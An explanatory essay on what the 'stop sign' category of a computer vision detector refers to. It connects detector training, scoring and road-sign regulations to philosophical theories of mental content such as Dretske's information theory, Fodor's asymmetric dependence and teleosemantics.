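# What a stop-sign detector's category refers to: stop signs, red octagons or something else

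## What is a stop-sign detector, and what might its category refer to?

A stop-sign detector is a computer vision program that finds stop signs in pictures. Driver-assistance systems use such programs to read the road, and many general-purpose detectors include stop signs in a longer list of everyday objects. Given a picture, the detector draws a box around a region, assigns the region to a category and attaches a score for its confidence. (A classifier, its simpler relative, gives the category only.)

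The detector's makers call one of its categories "stop sign", which suggests that it refers to stop signs. But the training pictures make this uncertain, because nearly every stop sign in them was a red octagon and nearly every red octagon was a stop sign. A program tuned to red octagons would therefore have scored almost as well.

Philosophers face the same kind of problem in explaining what thoughts are about. Dogs usually cause a person's dog-thoughts, but a fox in bad light sometimes causes one too. Philosophers have to explain why the thought is about dogs, which makes the fox a mistake, rather than about dogs-or-foxes, which would make it no mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reviews several decades of attempts and finds no answer that philosophers commonly accept. The same question arises for a detector, even though it is far simpler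 than a mind and engineers can in principle inspect every number inside it and every picture used to train it.

### How engineers train and score a detector

A detector is trained on pictures in which human annotators have drawn a box around each object of interest and given the box a category. *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (Kim, Henson and colleagues, 2020) describes how this works at the car-parts company Bosch, where the road-sign images to label can exceed ten million a year. After drawing a box, the annotator picks the matching sign from a small palette of prototypes, which are standard images from official sign conventions. Bosch did not expect annotators to know the traffic rules of the countries in the pictures. The United States alone has more than 800 federally approved signs, so the software used the picture's GPS data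 and visible features such as shape and colour to cut the candidates from 845 to about nine. The label "stop sign" can therefore come from someone who matched one image to another without thinking about traffic law.

During training the network receives a picture and computes, for each of many candidate regions, a raw number *z* for the stop-sign category. A standard formula squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1:

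*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The label supplies the target *y*, which is 1 if an annotator marked the region as a stop sign and 0 otherwise. A loss function then measures how far the score and the label disagree. A common choice, with many variants, is

loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

When the label is 1, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The slope of the loss with respect to *z* is *p* − *y*, so a confident wrong score produces a large correction and a score close to the label produces almost none. The training program goes through the whole collection many times, shifting each of the network's weights, often millions of them, slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A second loss term corrects the position of the boxes in the same way.

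This calculation depends only on the picture, through *p*, and the label, through *y*. Suppose that in some collection, regions contain a stop sign exactly when they contain a red octagon. Then each region has the same *y* whether the annotators were marking stop signs or red octagons. For any given weights, the loss is also the same in both cases, so training from the same starting point proceeds identically. Real collections contain some exceptions, so the correlation is only nearly perfect.

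After training, the user chooses a threshold, and the detector "fires" when a score exceeds it. A region that scores 0.65 makes the detector fire at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8, even though every number inside the network is the same in both cases.

Engineers then test the detector on labelled pictures that it did not train on. A detection counts as correct if the category matches and the detector's box overlaps the annotator's box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common minimum is 0.5. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a labelled object, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. If a test set holds 100 labelled stop signs and the detector draws 95 boxes, 90 of them correct, its precision is about 95% and its recall is 90%. Raising the confidence threshold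 usually increases precision but lowers recall, so researchers often report average precision, which combines the two across all thresholds.

All of these figures measure agreement with labels. If an annotator overlooks a stop sign behind a branch and the detector finds it, the detection counts as a false positive, although most people would say that the detector was right and the annotator wrong. If the test pictures come from the same sort of roads as the training pictures, a high score gives no more evidence than the training did about whether the category refers to stop signs or red octagons.

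### Content, vehicle and misrepresentation

Calling the detector "right" assumes that its state is about something. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about, and the content determines when the state is correct and when it is mistaken. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review spanning philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, treats a representation as a state inside an agent that has content or stands in for something, such as a part of the agent's surroundings. One of its opening examples is a self-driving car that identifies road signs from its cameras. The review adds that a single definition may not suit every field, or even every co-author.

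The vehicle is the physical or numerical state that carries the content. In a printed sentence, the ink is the vehicle and the meaning is the content. In a detector, the vehicle might be a score of 0.93 for the stop-sign category or a pattern of activation in an earlier layer. However precisely engineers measure the vehicle, they can't determine from the measurement alone what it represents.

A state misrepresents when it occurs without the thing it is about. If the category refers to stop signs and the detector fires at a red balloon, the firing misrepresents the balloon. Engineers also call it an error when the detector misses a stop sign, but it is less clear whether a miss is a misrepresentation. The low score could be a state with its own content, roughly "no stop sign here", which would be false. Or it could be the absence of a representation, in which case the detector has failed to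 do something useful but has represented nothing falsely.

A stop sign's meaning for drivers is easy to confuse with the content of a detector's state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the sign's meaning as an example of meaning by collective arrangement, since people have agreed to use certain large red octagons to tell one another to stop at an intersection. If the detector's state has content of its own, that content might be the sign, its shape or its message.

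### What a stop sign is

A stop sign is a traffic-control device that an authority puts up to tell drivers of a legal duty. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the rules for these devices in its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). The *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) defines signs by their function, and regulatory signs give notice of traffic laws or regulations. The manual requires a STOP sign (R1-1) wherever drivers approaching an intersection must always make a full stop.

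The manual also requires every STOP sign to be an octagon and allows no other sign that shape. The previous edition's illustration, FHWA's *Figure 2B-1. STOP and YIELD Signs and Plaques* (2009), shows a white border and the word STOP in white on a red background. The sign must be at least 30 inches across on an ordinary single-lane road, and its face may not carry secondary wording.

On American roads that follow the manual, an official sign is octagonal if and only if it is a stop sign. Regulators largely created this correlation, which makes the detector's category hard to interpret. FHWA says it standardises colours and shapes so that road users can quickly recognise the classes of sign, and a neural network can use such a reliable cue too.

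Much of the rest of the world follows the *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (1968), known as the Vienna Convention. It too starts with the sign's function. Sign B,2, "STOP", requires drivers to stop before entering the intersection and give way to traffic on the other road. Authorities are to put one up only where they think it advisable to make drivers stop, for instance because visibility is poor. The 1968 treaty gave each country a choice of two designs and required it to use the same one throughout its territory. Model B,2a is the red octagon with STOP in white. Model B,2b is a circle with a red rim, containing a red inverted triangle and the word STOP in a dark colour.

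That choice has since narrowed. *Acceptation d'amendements à la Convention* (United Nations, 2026) records that a set of amendments counted as accepted on 12 May 2026, because fewer than a third of the member countries had objected within a year. They enter into force on 12 November 2026, according to *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals* (2025) in the Dutch government's treaty database. A post on the OpenStreetMap mapping community's forum, *Upcoming overhaul of the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals*, says the amendments abolish the circular design in favour of the octagon, which affects Cuba and Pakistan, and do not bind Chile or the Netherlands, which rejected them. The design of a new circular stop sign in Pakistan would thus go from approved in October to forbidden in December without any change to a detector's weights.

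Countries outside these two systems have used other designs. AARoads Wiki's *Stop sign*, an article in a road enthusiasts' encyclopedia, lists Japan's solid red inverted triangle and a disc with a black cross that Zimbabwe used until 2016. People readily call all of these stop signs, which suggests that in ordinary speech the term depends more on a sign's function than on its appearance.

### Seven readings of the category

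A reading is a possible answer to the question of what the category refers to. A very similar question arises in neuroscience, where certain cells in the primary visual cortex respond when a brighter patch lies next to a darker one. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects in the world or a small element of visual texture. Seven readings of the detector's category are worth distinguishing.

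On the first reading, the detector's state is about stop signs, that is, devices that an authority has put up to make drivers stop, whatever they look like. The makers had this meaning in mind when they named the category.

On the "red octagon" reading, the state is about a colour and a shape that objects have independently of law and custom. A red octagonal tabletop would belong to the category.

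A third reading is "anything that looks like a stop sign". This includes good imitations and excludes genuine stop signs of unfamiliar design. It also depends on the observer, since Japan's triangular stop sign looks like one to a driver from Osaka but may look like a yield sign to a driver from Ohio.

Another reading that ties the category to people is "whatever annotators would label a stop sign". The boundary then depends on the annotators' instructions, including whether they should mark toys, posters and the backs of signs. This reading includes the sign behind the branch even if an annotator overlooked it, because the annotator would have marked it with a second look.

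On the fifth candidate, "a pattern of light at the camera", the category refers to the light reaching the camera rather than to anything in the street. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same possibility for vision. A dog causes a pattern on the retina, which in turn causes the thought, so a theory has to explain why the thought is about the dog and not the retinal pattern. One can test this reading against "red octagon" with cut-out shapes, because a regular octagon seen at an angle projects a squeezed shape onto the sensor, while a board of another shape can be cut and tilted so that it projects a regular octagon.

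On the sixth reading, the category refers to anything that triggers the detector. If the detector fires at stop signs, some red umbrellas and a certain kind of static, its category refers to stop signs or those umbrellas or that static. What triggers the detector depends on the threshold, so raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 changes what the category refers to. The detector also can't fire by mistake, because the category includes anything that triggers it.

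Finally, the detector's firing might mean "stop here". A car that brakes whenever its detector fires responds to the firing much as a driver responds to the sign. On this reading, the firing indicates a duty to stop at that place, so it would be equally correct at a red traffic light or in front of a police officer with a raised hand.

On an ordinary American street the seven readings nearly always agree. Anyone who wants to choose between them needs objects on which they part.

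### Seven test objects

The first object is an ordinary stop sign, as a baseline. The second is a blue octagonal sign on private land with the word STOP on it. Property owners in Hawaii sometimes use blue and green stop signs, according to AARoads Wiki. The third is Japan's red triangular stop sign. The fourth is a red octagonal board with a restaurant's name on it. The fifth is a stop sign printed on clothing, and the sixth is a real stop sign lying face up in a road crew's truck. The seventh is a real stop sign in its proper place, with stickers that make the detector miss it. Researchers have caused this kind of failure on purpose.

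The table shows whether each object belongs to the category under each reading. "Depends" means the reading is not precise enough to tell. "If it fires" means you have to test a particular detector to find out.

| Object | Stop sign | Red octagon | Looks like a stop sign | Annotators would label it so | Pattern of light | List of triggers | "Stop here" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
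| Blue STOP sign on private land | depends | no | depends | depends | no | if it fires | yes |
| Japan's triangular stop sign | yes | no | depends | depends | no | if it fires | yes |
| Restaurant's octagonal board | no | yes | depends | no | depends | if it fires | no |
| Stop sign printed on clothing | no | yes | yes | depends | yes | if it fires | no |
| Real sign lying in a truck | depends | yes | yes | depends | yes | if it fires | no |
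| Stickered sign that the detector misses | yes | yes | yes | yes | depends | no | yes |

Some of these cells need defending. The blue sign is used to make drivers stop, as a stop sign is, but it is the wrong colour and was put up on a landowner's authority. FHWA's manual also covers roadways within a site that are open to public travel, and a blue sign there would break its rules. On a gated estate, the owner's wish may be the only authority. Whether that is enough to make the blue sign a stop sign depends on what "stop sign" means, which experiments on the detector can't settle.

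The sign in the truck shows that "stop sign" is ambiguous in another way, because the term can mean a manufactured object or a sign that is in force. As an object, it is an R1-1, and the road crew would call it a stop sign. But it is not in force, because FHWA requires regulatory signs to stand at or near the place where the regulation applies, and this one regulates nothing. The manual also provides for a folding STOP sign that displays its message only during a power cut at a signalised intersection. One could say that the folding sign is always a stop sign but only sometimes in force, or that it becomes a stop sign when it opens. Among the test objects, the sign in the truck clearly does not fit "stop here", but whether it fits "stop sign" depends on which meaning is chosen.

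From far enough away, the camera cannot resolve the lettering on the restaurant's board and receives the same light as it would from a stop sign, but not from close up. The *Convention on Road Signs and Signals* requires its members to ban any board that might be confused with a road sign. This rule makes sense only if something can look like a road sign without being one.

Annotators' labels depend on the task they are given. In the system that Kim and colleagues describe, a photograph's location narrows the set of prototypes an annotator can choose from. A photograph from Tokyo could bring up the Japanese prototype, so the annotator could put Japan's triangular stop sign in the stop-sign category. An annotator with only American prototypes would probably put it in another category or leave it out.

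Suppose the detector receives an image of the restaurant's red octagonal board, taken from across a car park but close enough for the lettering to be legible, and fires with a score of 0.92. The pixels, activations and score are the same however we interpret the category, but whether the firing is correct depends on what the category refers to. If it refers to stop signs, the firing is a misrepresentation. If it refers to red octagons, the firing is correct. It is also correct if the category refers to everything that triggers the detector, as any firing would be. If the category means "stop here", the firing is a mistake, since nobody has to stop for a restaurant.

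The readings also differ on which low scores are errors. Suppose that the same detector gives Japan's triangular stop sign a score of 0.04. On the "stop sign" reading it has missed one, but on the "red octagon" reading the low score is correct. A low score for the stickered sign is harder to defend, because it is a stop sign, it is red and octagonal, and drivers still have to stop at it. Of the seven readings, only the list of triggers clearly makes that score correct, because a sign that doesn't trigger the detector isn't on the list.

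An engineer who has to repair the system faces the same question. Stop signs in Japan are triangles. If the category refers to stop signs, a detector that ignores these triangles is defective and needs more training pictures. If it refers to red octagons, the detector is working correctly, and whoever installed it in Japan is at fault.

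## Does the category refer to whatever makes the detector fire?

The category might refer to whatever makes the detector fire. Smoke is a sign of fire because fires cause smoke, and perhaps the detector's output is about stop signs because stop signs cause it. A theory built on this idea relies only on causes and frequencies, which engineers can measure without asking what anyone meant by a label.

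### The information in a firing

The philosopher Fred Dretske developed the idea in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*. By the definition in his *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is exactly 1 given the signal, and would have been less than 1 without it. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if its reading makes that certain.

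Suppose that a detector fires 108 times in a month of driving: at 100 stop signs, 5 red octagonal advertisements and 3 round red lamps. If these counts reflect how the detector behaves in general, then

P(stop sign | fires) = 100/108 ≈ 0.926

P(red octagon | fires) = 105/108 ≈ 0.972

P(stop sign, red octagonal advertisement or round red lamp | fires) = 108/108 = 1

The 0.926 is the detector's precision. Because it is below 1, a firing does not carry the information that there is a stop sign. It does not carry the information that there is a red octagon either, since that figure is only 0.972. The list of all three kinds of object reaches 1, and so does anything broader, such as "something red". Dretske accepts that a signal carries many pieces of information at once. For example, a signal that something is a square also carries the information that it is a rectangle, and that it is "a circle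 or a square". But he counts only the most specific information as the content of a thought, which here favours the list over "something red". If the list is the content, the detector was right all 108 times, including the three times it fired at a lamp.

Dretske gives three reasons for requiring certainty, rather than high probability, before saying that a signal carries information. First, if a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that a board is red (probability 0.91) and the information that it is octagonal (also 0.91) but not the information that it is both, because the probability of both might be below 0.9. Second, information would be lost as one device passed it to the next. If a line in the car's log makes it 0.91 probable that the detector fired, and a firing makes a stop sign 0.91 probable, the line may make a stop sign only about 0.83 probable.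 Third, someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that the person has the information that it is.

Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on the book, thinks Dretske is wrong to require a probability of 1, though he does not consider the mistake fatal to the general plan. A lower threshold would not do much to settle what the detector's category refers to. A threshold of 0.95 admits "red octagon" but not "stop sign", a threshold of 0.9 admits both, and nothing about the detector or the road gives a reason to choose one over the other. The probabilities also depend on what the car happens to pass. If it had passed ten more red octagonal advertisements and the detector had fired at them all, P(stop sign | fires) would have been 0.847, even with the same network weights.

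Dretske makes certainty easier to reach by taking some background conditions as given. The spring in a voltmeter could break, but engineers assume it works when they ask what the needle indicates. Dretske calls such assumptions channel conditions, and he admits that choosing them involves some pragmatic judgement. If someone similarly assumed that roadsides contain no round red lamps, a firing would carry the information that there is a red octagon. If they also assumed that there are no octagonal advertisements, it would carry the information that there is a stop sign. But then their choice of assumptions determines the reading. It is also odd to set aside a possibility that came true five times last month.

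Dretske requires a lawful connection, so counting how often the detector's firings match stop signs is not enough to establish what information they carry. If all the spheres in some region happen to be plastic, a state that depends on an object's being spherical carries no information that it is plastic. Similarly, a detector tuned to colour and shape might spend a year on roads with no red octagonal advertisements. Its firings would match stop signs every time, but if the absence of advertisements was luck, they would carry only the information that there was a red octagon. In the United States the match comes from regulation, which is neither luck nor a law of nature, and it is not obvious how Dretske's definition should treat it.

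The definition also ignores misses. A detector that fired at one stop sign in a hundred, and at nothing else, could satisfy it perfectly.

### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the difficulty with the lamps its usual name, the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a disjunction, an "A or B". The fox that passes for a dog in bad light is one example. In the standard example, somebody mistakes a cow for a horse at night. If a thought means whatever causes it, this thought means "horse or cow in the dark", so it is true.

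Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) traces the problem to causation. If a thought's truth condition is the state of affairs that caused the thought, then that condition must hold, because only things that happen can cause anything. Every thought to which the theory assigns a truth condition is therefore true.

The philosopher Robert Cummins gives a reason not to exclude lamps just because they trigger the detector only now and then. In *Covariance II*, a chapter on theories of this family, he argues that one can always make a cause reliable by describing the case in enough detail. His argument is especially strong for a detector, because a trained network normally gives the same score to the same pixels. If a round red lamp in drizzle at 40 metres made it fire once, an identical picture will make it fire again.

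Another possible fix is to count only what triggers the detector in normal conditions, such as daylight and short range. This might exclude the lamps, but it would not exclude the advertisements, which are just as red and octagonal in daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes Fodor's objection that even if a state means "dog" in good light, the theory still has to explain why it doesn't mean "dog or fox" in bad light, when foxes cause it too.

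Measuring the statistical connection more finely doesn't help either. Baker and colleagues compare someone with normal sight to someone wearing prism glasses that turn the image upside down. Both people's internal states carry the same amount of information about the scene, so that amount gives no reason to say that either person is misrepresenting it. Likewise, if an engineer replaced every score *p* with 1 − *p*, the new scores would carry exactly as much information about stop signs as the old ones.

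One could accept that the category refers to everything on the list of things that make the detector fire, so that no firing is an error. Fodor suggested in 1984 that the conclusion that false belief is in a certain sense impossible might be "more acceptable than at first appears". *Representation in large language models* (2025) offers some support for a different reason. It discusses Harding's proposal that a network's internal state represents a feature only if it carries information about the feature, the network uses that information, and the state could misrepresent the feature. The paper rejects the third requirement as a test of whether something is a representation, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce success at a particular task. But dropping the requirement doesn't determine what the representation is about. An engineer who accepts the list can still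 record the lamps as false positives, but only by comparing the firings with annotators' labels, which are outside the detector.

### Dretske's learning period

For Dretske, information cannot be false. He compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a duck. Beliefs can be false, so he gave their content a different source. A patch of blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers gave blue ink the function of carrying that information, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it on dry land. Dretske thought that a state in the head acquires its function through learning. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals and corrects the child's mistakes until some internal state responds to the information that a thing is a bird. The learning period fixes the state's content, so if the child later points at an aeroplane and says "bird", the state still means "bird"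 and the child is wrong.

A detector's learning period is its training. If training gave the category the content "stop sign", then firing at a lamp a month later is a mistake.

Dretske saw that a learner might pick up something other than the intended lesson. Every sample of water a child sees also contains oxygen, so he asks why the child learns the concept of water rather than oxygen. His answer is to test the child on rust or air, which contain oxygen but are not water. If the child doesn't call them water, the child had not learned to respond to oxygen. The concept the child has learned depends on which properties of the samples cause the response.

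The same test counts against the "stop sign" reading. Red octagonal advertisements play the same role for the detector as rust does for the child, and the detector fires at them. So it seems to have learned "red octagon". But it also fires at round red lamps, so by the same reasoning it has learned something broader. To avoid concluding that the category includes everything that makes the detector fire, Dretske would need to say which of its responses after training show what it has learned and which are errors. The oxygen example doesn't supply a rule for this, because the child in it always answers correctly.

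The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out two other objections from Fodor. One is that learning has no clear end after which misuses count as mistakes, since children use words both correctly and incorrectly for years. This matters less for a detector, because engineers stop training at a definite step and often freeze the weights, although they may resume training later with new pictures.

Fodor's other objection concerns what would have happened if an untypical object had turned up earlier. A student might learn to recognise dogs, finish the lessons and then take a fox for a dog. The student would have made the same response if the fox had appeared on the last day of lessons, so it seems just as fair to say that the student had learned "dog or fox" all along. Likewise, the detector would have fired at a picture of a round red lamp if one had come up in the last step of training.

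A defender can point out that the lamp would have had a label of 0, so the training program would have corrected the weights to lower the score. One such correction is usually small, and the detector might well have fired at the next lamp. More importantly, the lamp's label would have been 0 because people had decided to mark stop signs and not lamps. Fodor's complaint is that an appeal to the teacher's intentions uses one meaning to explain another. This is a serious fault in a theory of how thoughts come to mean anything at all. It is a smaller fault in a theory of detectors, whose makers already have thoughts about stop signs, but it does mean that the answer no longer comes from what triggers the detector. (Theories of selected function look instead at why training kept a response.)

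Cummins adds that learners seldom reach perfection. Dretske's account requires a period in which the state occurs only when its content is true, but many detectors still fire at the wrong things in their training pictures when training ends.

### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution, which he first published in 1987, does without a learning period. He noticed that cows in the dark cause horse-thoughts only because horses do. Somebody who learned to tell the two apart at night would stop having horse-thoughts about cows but would go on having them about horses. He called this one-way relation asymmetric dependence. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's statement of the theory, a symbol means X if three conditions hold:

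- It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
- Anything else that causes the symbol does so only because Xs do, and Xs do not depend on those other causes in the same way.
- The dependence holds at a single time, so that breaking the link from Xs would break the other links at once.

Suppose a trained detector responds to stop signs because they are red and octagonal. There are several ways to break the links between objects and its firings.

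| Change | Do stop signs still trigger it? | Do red octagonal advertisements? |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities repaint all stop signs blue | no | yes |
| Advertisers repaint all the octagonal boards blue | yes | no |
| Engineers remove the network's response to red octagons | no | no |

If the authorities repainted stop signs another colour, red octagons would still trigger the detector but stop signs wouldn't. No equally simple change would produce the reverse, because the network would have to respond to something else about the signs, such as their lettering. So the detector's response to stop signs depends on its response to red octagons, but not vice versa, which favours "red octagon" as what the category refers to.

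The "stop sign" reading requires that the advertisements trigger the detector only because stop signs do. This holds if we imagine the engineers' change, which stops both from triggering it, but not if we imagine the repainted signs. Cummins makes the same point about a person who mistakes shrews for mice. To get the one-way dependence that Fodor wants, we have to imagine changing the person's responses in one case and the shrews' appearance in the other. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against switching what we vary in this way, but he doubts that the resulting dependence explains why a thought means "mouse".

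For the category to refer to red octagons, the lamps must trigger the detector only because red octagons do. This is plausible if a distant lamp blurs into a few red pixels that look much like a distant octagon. It is false if the network has a separate route from round red glows to the same score. Either way, an engineer can write a score of 0.99 directly into the computer's memory. Philosophers have raised the same objection about people, since an electrode could trigger their brain states without any dog or horse playing a part. If the second condition is applied strictly, such a cause violates it, and the theory gives the state no content.

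The theory may also imply that the category refers to a pattern of light. Red octagons make the detector fire only by producing certain patterns of light. If a filter over the lens turned red to grey, red octagons would stop triggering the detector, but the old patterns would still trigger it if someone fed them in. The reasoning that favoured "red octagon" over "stop sign" would then favour the pattern over the red octagon. Boghossian, in *Naturalizing Content*, quotes Fodor's reply to a similar worry about thoughts of cows. Fodor argues that almost any glimpse or sound can make someone think of a cow, given suitable background beliefs, so there is no definite set of patterns for the thought to be about.

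That reply is weaker for a detector, which has no background beliefs. An input of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values each contains 1,228,800 numbers, each with 256 possible values. For given weights and a given threshold, the set of pictures that make the detector fire is therefore finite and definite, although it is too large to write out. But the network could stop responding to any one of these pictures and still fire at red octagons in general, so only the set as a whole could play the part that Fodor's theory requires.

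Red octagons trigger the finished detector because the stop signs in its training pictures were red octagons. If those signs had been red triangles, as in Japan, training would probably have produced a detector that fired at triangles and ignored octagons, and stop signs would still have triggered it. This favours the view that the category refers to stop signs. But stop signs trigger the detector because annotators labelled them. If the annotators had marked yield signs instead, the detector would now fire at yield signs.

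Fodor's third condition excludes this history. He needs it because of cases like Pavlov's dogs. They salivated at a bell only because they had first salivated at food, but salivation doesn't mean "food" the way a thought does. Cummins finds the condition "rather ad hoc" and describes a girl, Broomhilda, whose tribe needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that she learns to catch them by practising on shrews. Her internal state responds to shrews only because the tribe wants mice, and it would respond to mice only because she practised on shrews. Neither link is more basic, yet Cummins thinks her state clearly means "mouse". A company that trained a detector entirely on computer-drawn stop signs would be in much the same position as the tribe. Most people would say its detector was for real signs, but they would be relying on what the company wanted.

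The detector doesn't fire at the stickered sign, the seventh test object, even though the sign is a red octagon. Cummins asks why a cat-thought isn't just about the cats that cause it, if some cats never do. Similarly, the category might refer only to red octagons without stickers. To avoid this conclusion, Fodor has to say that any red octagon would trigger the detector if it had a fair chance, and then explain what a fair chance is without defining it as one in which the detector makes no mistake.

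### Kripke on dispositions to err

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a more general objection to the idea that a person's responses determine what they mean. He imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and asked what makes it true that this person means addition by "plus" rather than "quaddition", which gives the same answer as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. One proposal is that the person means addition because they are disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57. Kripke objected that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry still means addition and gets the sum wrong, but if dispositions determined meaning, this person would be correctly calculating some other function.

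A detector's dispositions are unusually easy to study, because its weights and threshold fix its response to every possible picture. It is disposed to fire at the restaurant's octagonal board and not to fire at the stickered sign, but we couldn't tell from a complete record of its responses alone which ones are errors. Kripke argued that counting only dispositions in ideal conditions doesn't solve this problem, because we can't identify the conditions in which a person makes no mistakes without first assuming what the person means.

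Kripke also discussed machines such as calculators, which can melt or slip a gear. Nothing in a calculator's physical behaviour distinguishes a breakdown from the correct running of a different, stranger program. Kripke held that what counts as a malfunction depends on the program the designer intended. That is only limited help with a stop-sign detector, because its designers wrote the training program and chose the labels, but nobody wrote down the rule that its weights follow.

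Some researchers treat a network's errors as departures from a simpler algorithm that it nearly carries out. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network that almost matches a circuit for comparing shapes. When the network treats two different shapes as the same and gives the wrong label, it is natural, according to the paper, to call its internal state a misrepresentation. Kripke's question then becomes which algorithm to compare the network with. The rule "red and octagonal" accounts for 105 of the 108 firings in the worked example, so the other three count as errors. A rule with an extra clause for lamps accounts for all 108, so none do. Preferring the shorter rule may be reasonable, but the firings alone don't require it.

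### Mistakes as bad predictions

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, face the same problem when they name what they find. In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on the online forum LessWrong, johnswentworth and Petersen (2025) argue that most interpretability methods look for correlations, such as a pattern of activation that occurs if and only if a picture contains a horse. If the network sometimes misclassifies a cow as a horse, the state that represents horses won't fit that description. A researcher may then conclude that the state has several meanings, when it only means "horse" and sometimes occurs by mistake.

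Petersen applies this to an image classifier that labels a raccoon as a cat. People call the label a mistake because they want the classifier to pick out real cats, but the information in its weights fits cats and that raccoon equally well. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related point about evidence that different AI models develop similar internal structures. Two companies' detectors might sort thousands of pictures in nearly the same way, but that would not show whether both categories refer to stop signs or both refer to red octagons.

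The dialogue suggests resolving this by asking what training optimised a state to do. One reader, commenting on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, preferred a test that doesn't depend on the state's history. Under this test, a horse-state that occurs in front of a cow is mistaken if and only if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse is therefore mistaken if it reveals a cow. But if they expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, they were not mistaken, and their state may have meant "horse or cow at night".

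The test gives the right result for the person at the window, and it can also distinguish between readings. A driver who takes the restaurant's board for a stop sign wrongly expects to see the word STOP up close, while a driver who notices only a red octagon correctly expects it to look red and octagonal from the next lane too.

A simple detector processes one picture at a time and makes no predictions about the next, so none can turn out false. By this test, it makes no error when it fires at the restaurant's board or at a lamp.

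During training, the loss function compares the detector's score with the annotator's label, so one could read the score as a prediction of that label. A mistaken firing would then be a mistake about what annotators would label, which is a different reading of the category from "stop sign". On the road, there is also no label to compare the score with.

The other option is to look for predictions elsewhere in the car. Many driving systems include a tracker, which estimates the box's position and size in the next frame. Those estimates can be just as accurate for the restaurant's board as for a stop sign. A planning program that predicts that the car in front will brake at a stop sign would make a wrong prediction when the detector fires at the board. But a phone app that used the same detector to count signs in holiday photographs would have no planner, so firing at the board would not lead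 to a bad prediction.

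## Does training make the category refer to stop signs?

A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. On the most widely held account of biological function, an organ's function is the effect that explains why natural selection kept organs of its kind, and hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Teleosemantic theories explain mistaken thoughts in a similar way. On these theories, what a state is about depends on the function of the state, or of the system that produces or uses it. A state can be mistaken because things often fail to perform their functions.

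Considering why training kept a response helps with false alarms. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau 2016) discusses the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have separate calls for leopards, eagles and snakes, and look up when they hear the eagle call. Suppose the monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. The call still means "eagle", because looking up at a cloud is wasted effort, and selection kept the call for the few occasions when there was an eagle. The round red lamps that make a detector fire can be treated like the clouds. Firing at a lamp would have raised the loss during training, so lamps are not part of why training kept the response.

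The restaurant's red octagonal board is a harder case, because training did favour a response to red octagons. Philosophers have argued for decades about a very similar case, with a frog in place of the detector.

### The frog and the pellet

A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are usually flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the signal in the frog's visual system refers to.

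The philosopher Ruth Millikan holds that what a frog's visual signal means depends on the part of the frog that uses it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains, the visual system produces the signal and the prey-catching system uses it. Selection kept the prey-catching system because it fed the frog, which it could do only when there was food where the signal indicated. The signal therefore means "frog food here", and a frog that snaps at a pellet is mistaken.

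Karen Neander bases the signal's meaning on the function of the visual system that produces it, which is to respond to certain things. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that earlier frogs had, and no frog's eye has ever been sensitive to nutritional value. The signal therefore means "small, dark, moving thing", which correctly describes the pellet. A frog can still make a mistake on this account, as when one with brain damage snaps at an experimenter's hand, which is neither small nor dark. Neander adds that selection favoured a response to the light on the retina only as a means of responding to the object, so the signal is about the object and not the light.

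Paul Pietroski invented a creature, the kimu, to show what is odd about Millikan's answer. Kimu like red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise, and this happens to keep them away from snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Selection preserved their response to red for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the inner state that red causes in them means "no snorf this way", even though a kimu may never have met a snorf and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this. She replies that the properties a creature represents need not be the ones that cause its states, since otherwise no animal could represent food as nourishing.

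Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, raises the opposite objection to Neander. If the signal means only "small, dark, moving thing", then a toad that starves while surrounded by pellets has still represented its surroundings correctly, so its representations don't help explain why it starves.

On Neander's approach, the detector's category refers to something like red octagons. The network is sensitive to colour and shape, but not to whether an authority put a board up, since a perfect copy of a stop sign would get the same score. So the detector makes no mistake when it fires at the restaurant's board, or when it gives Japan's triangular stop sign a low score.

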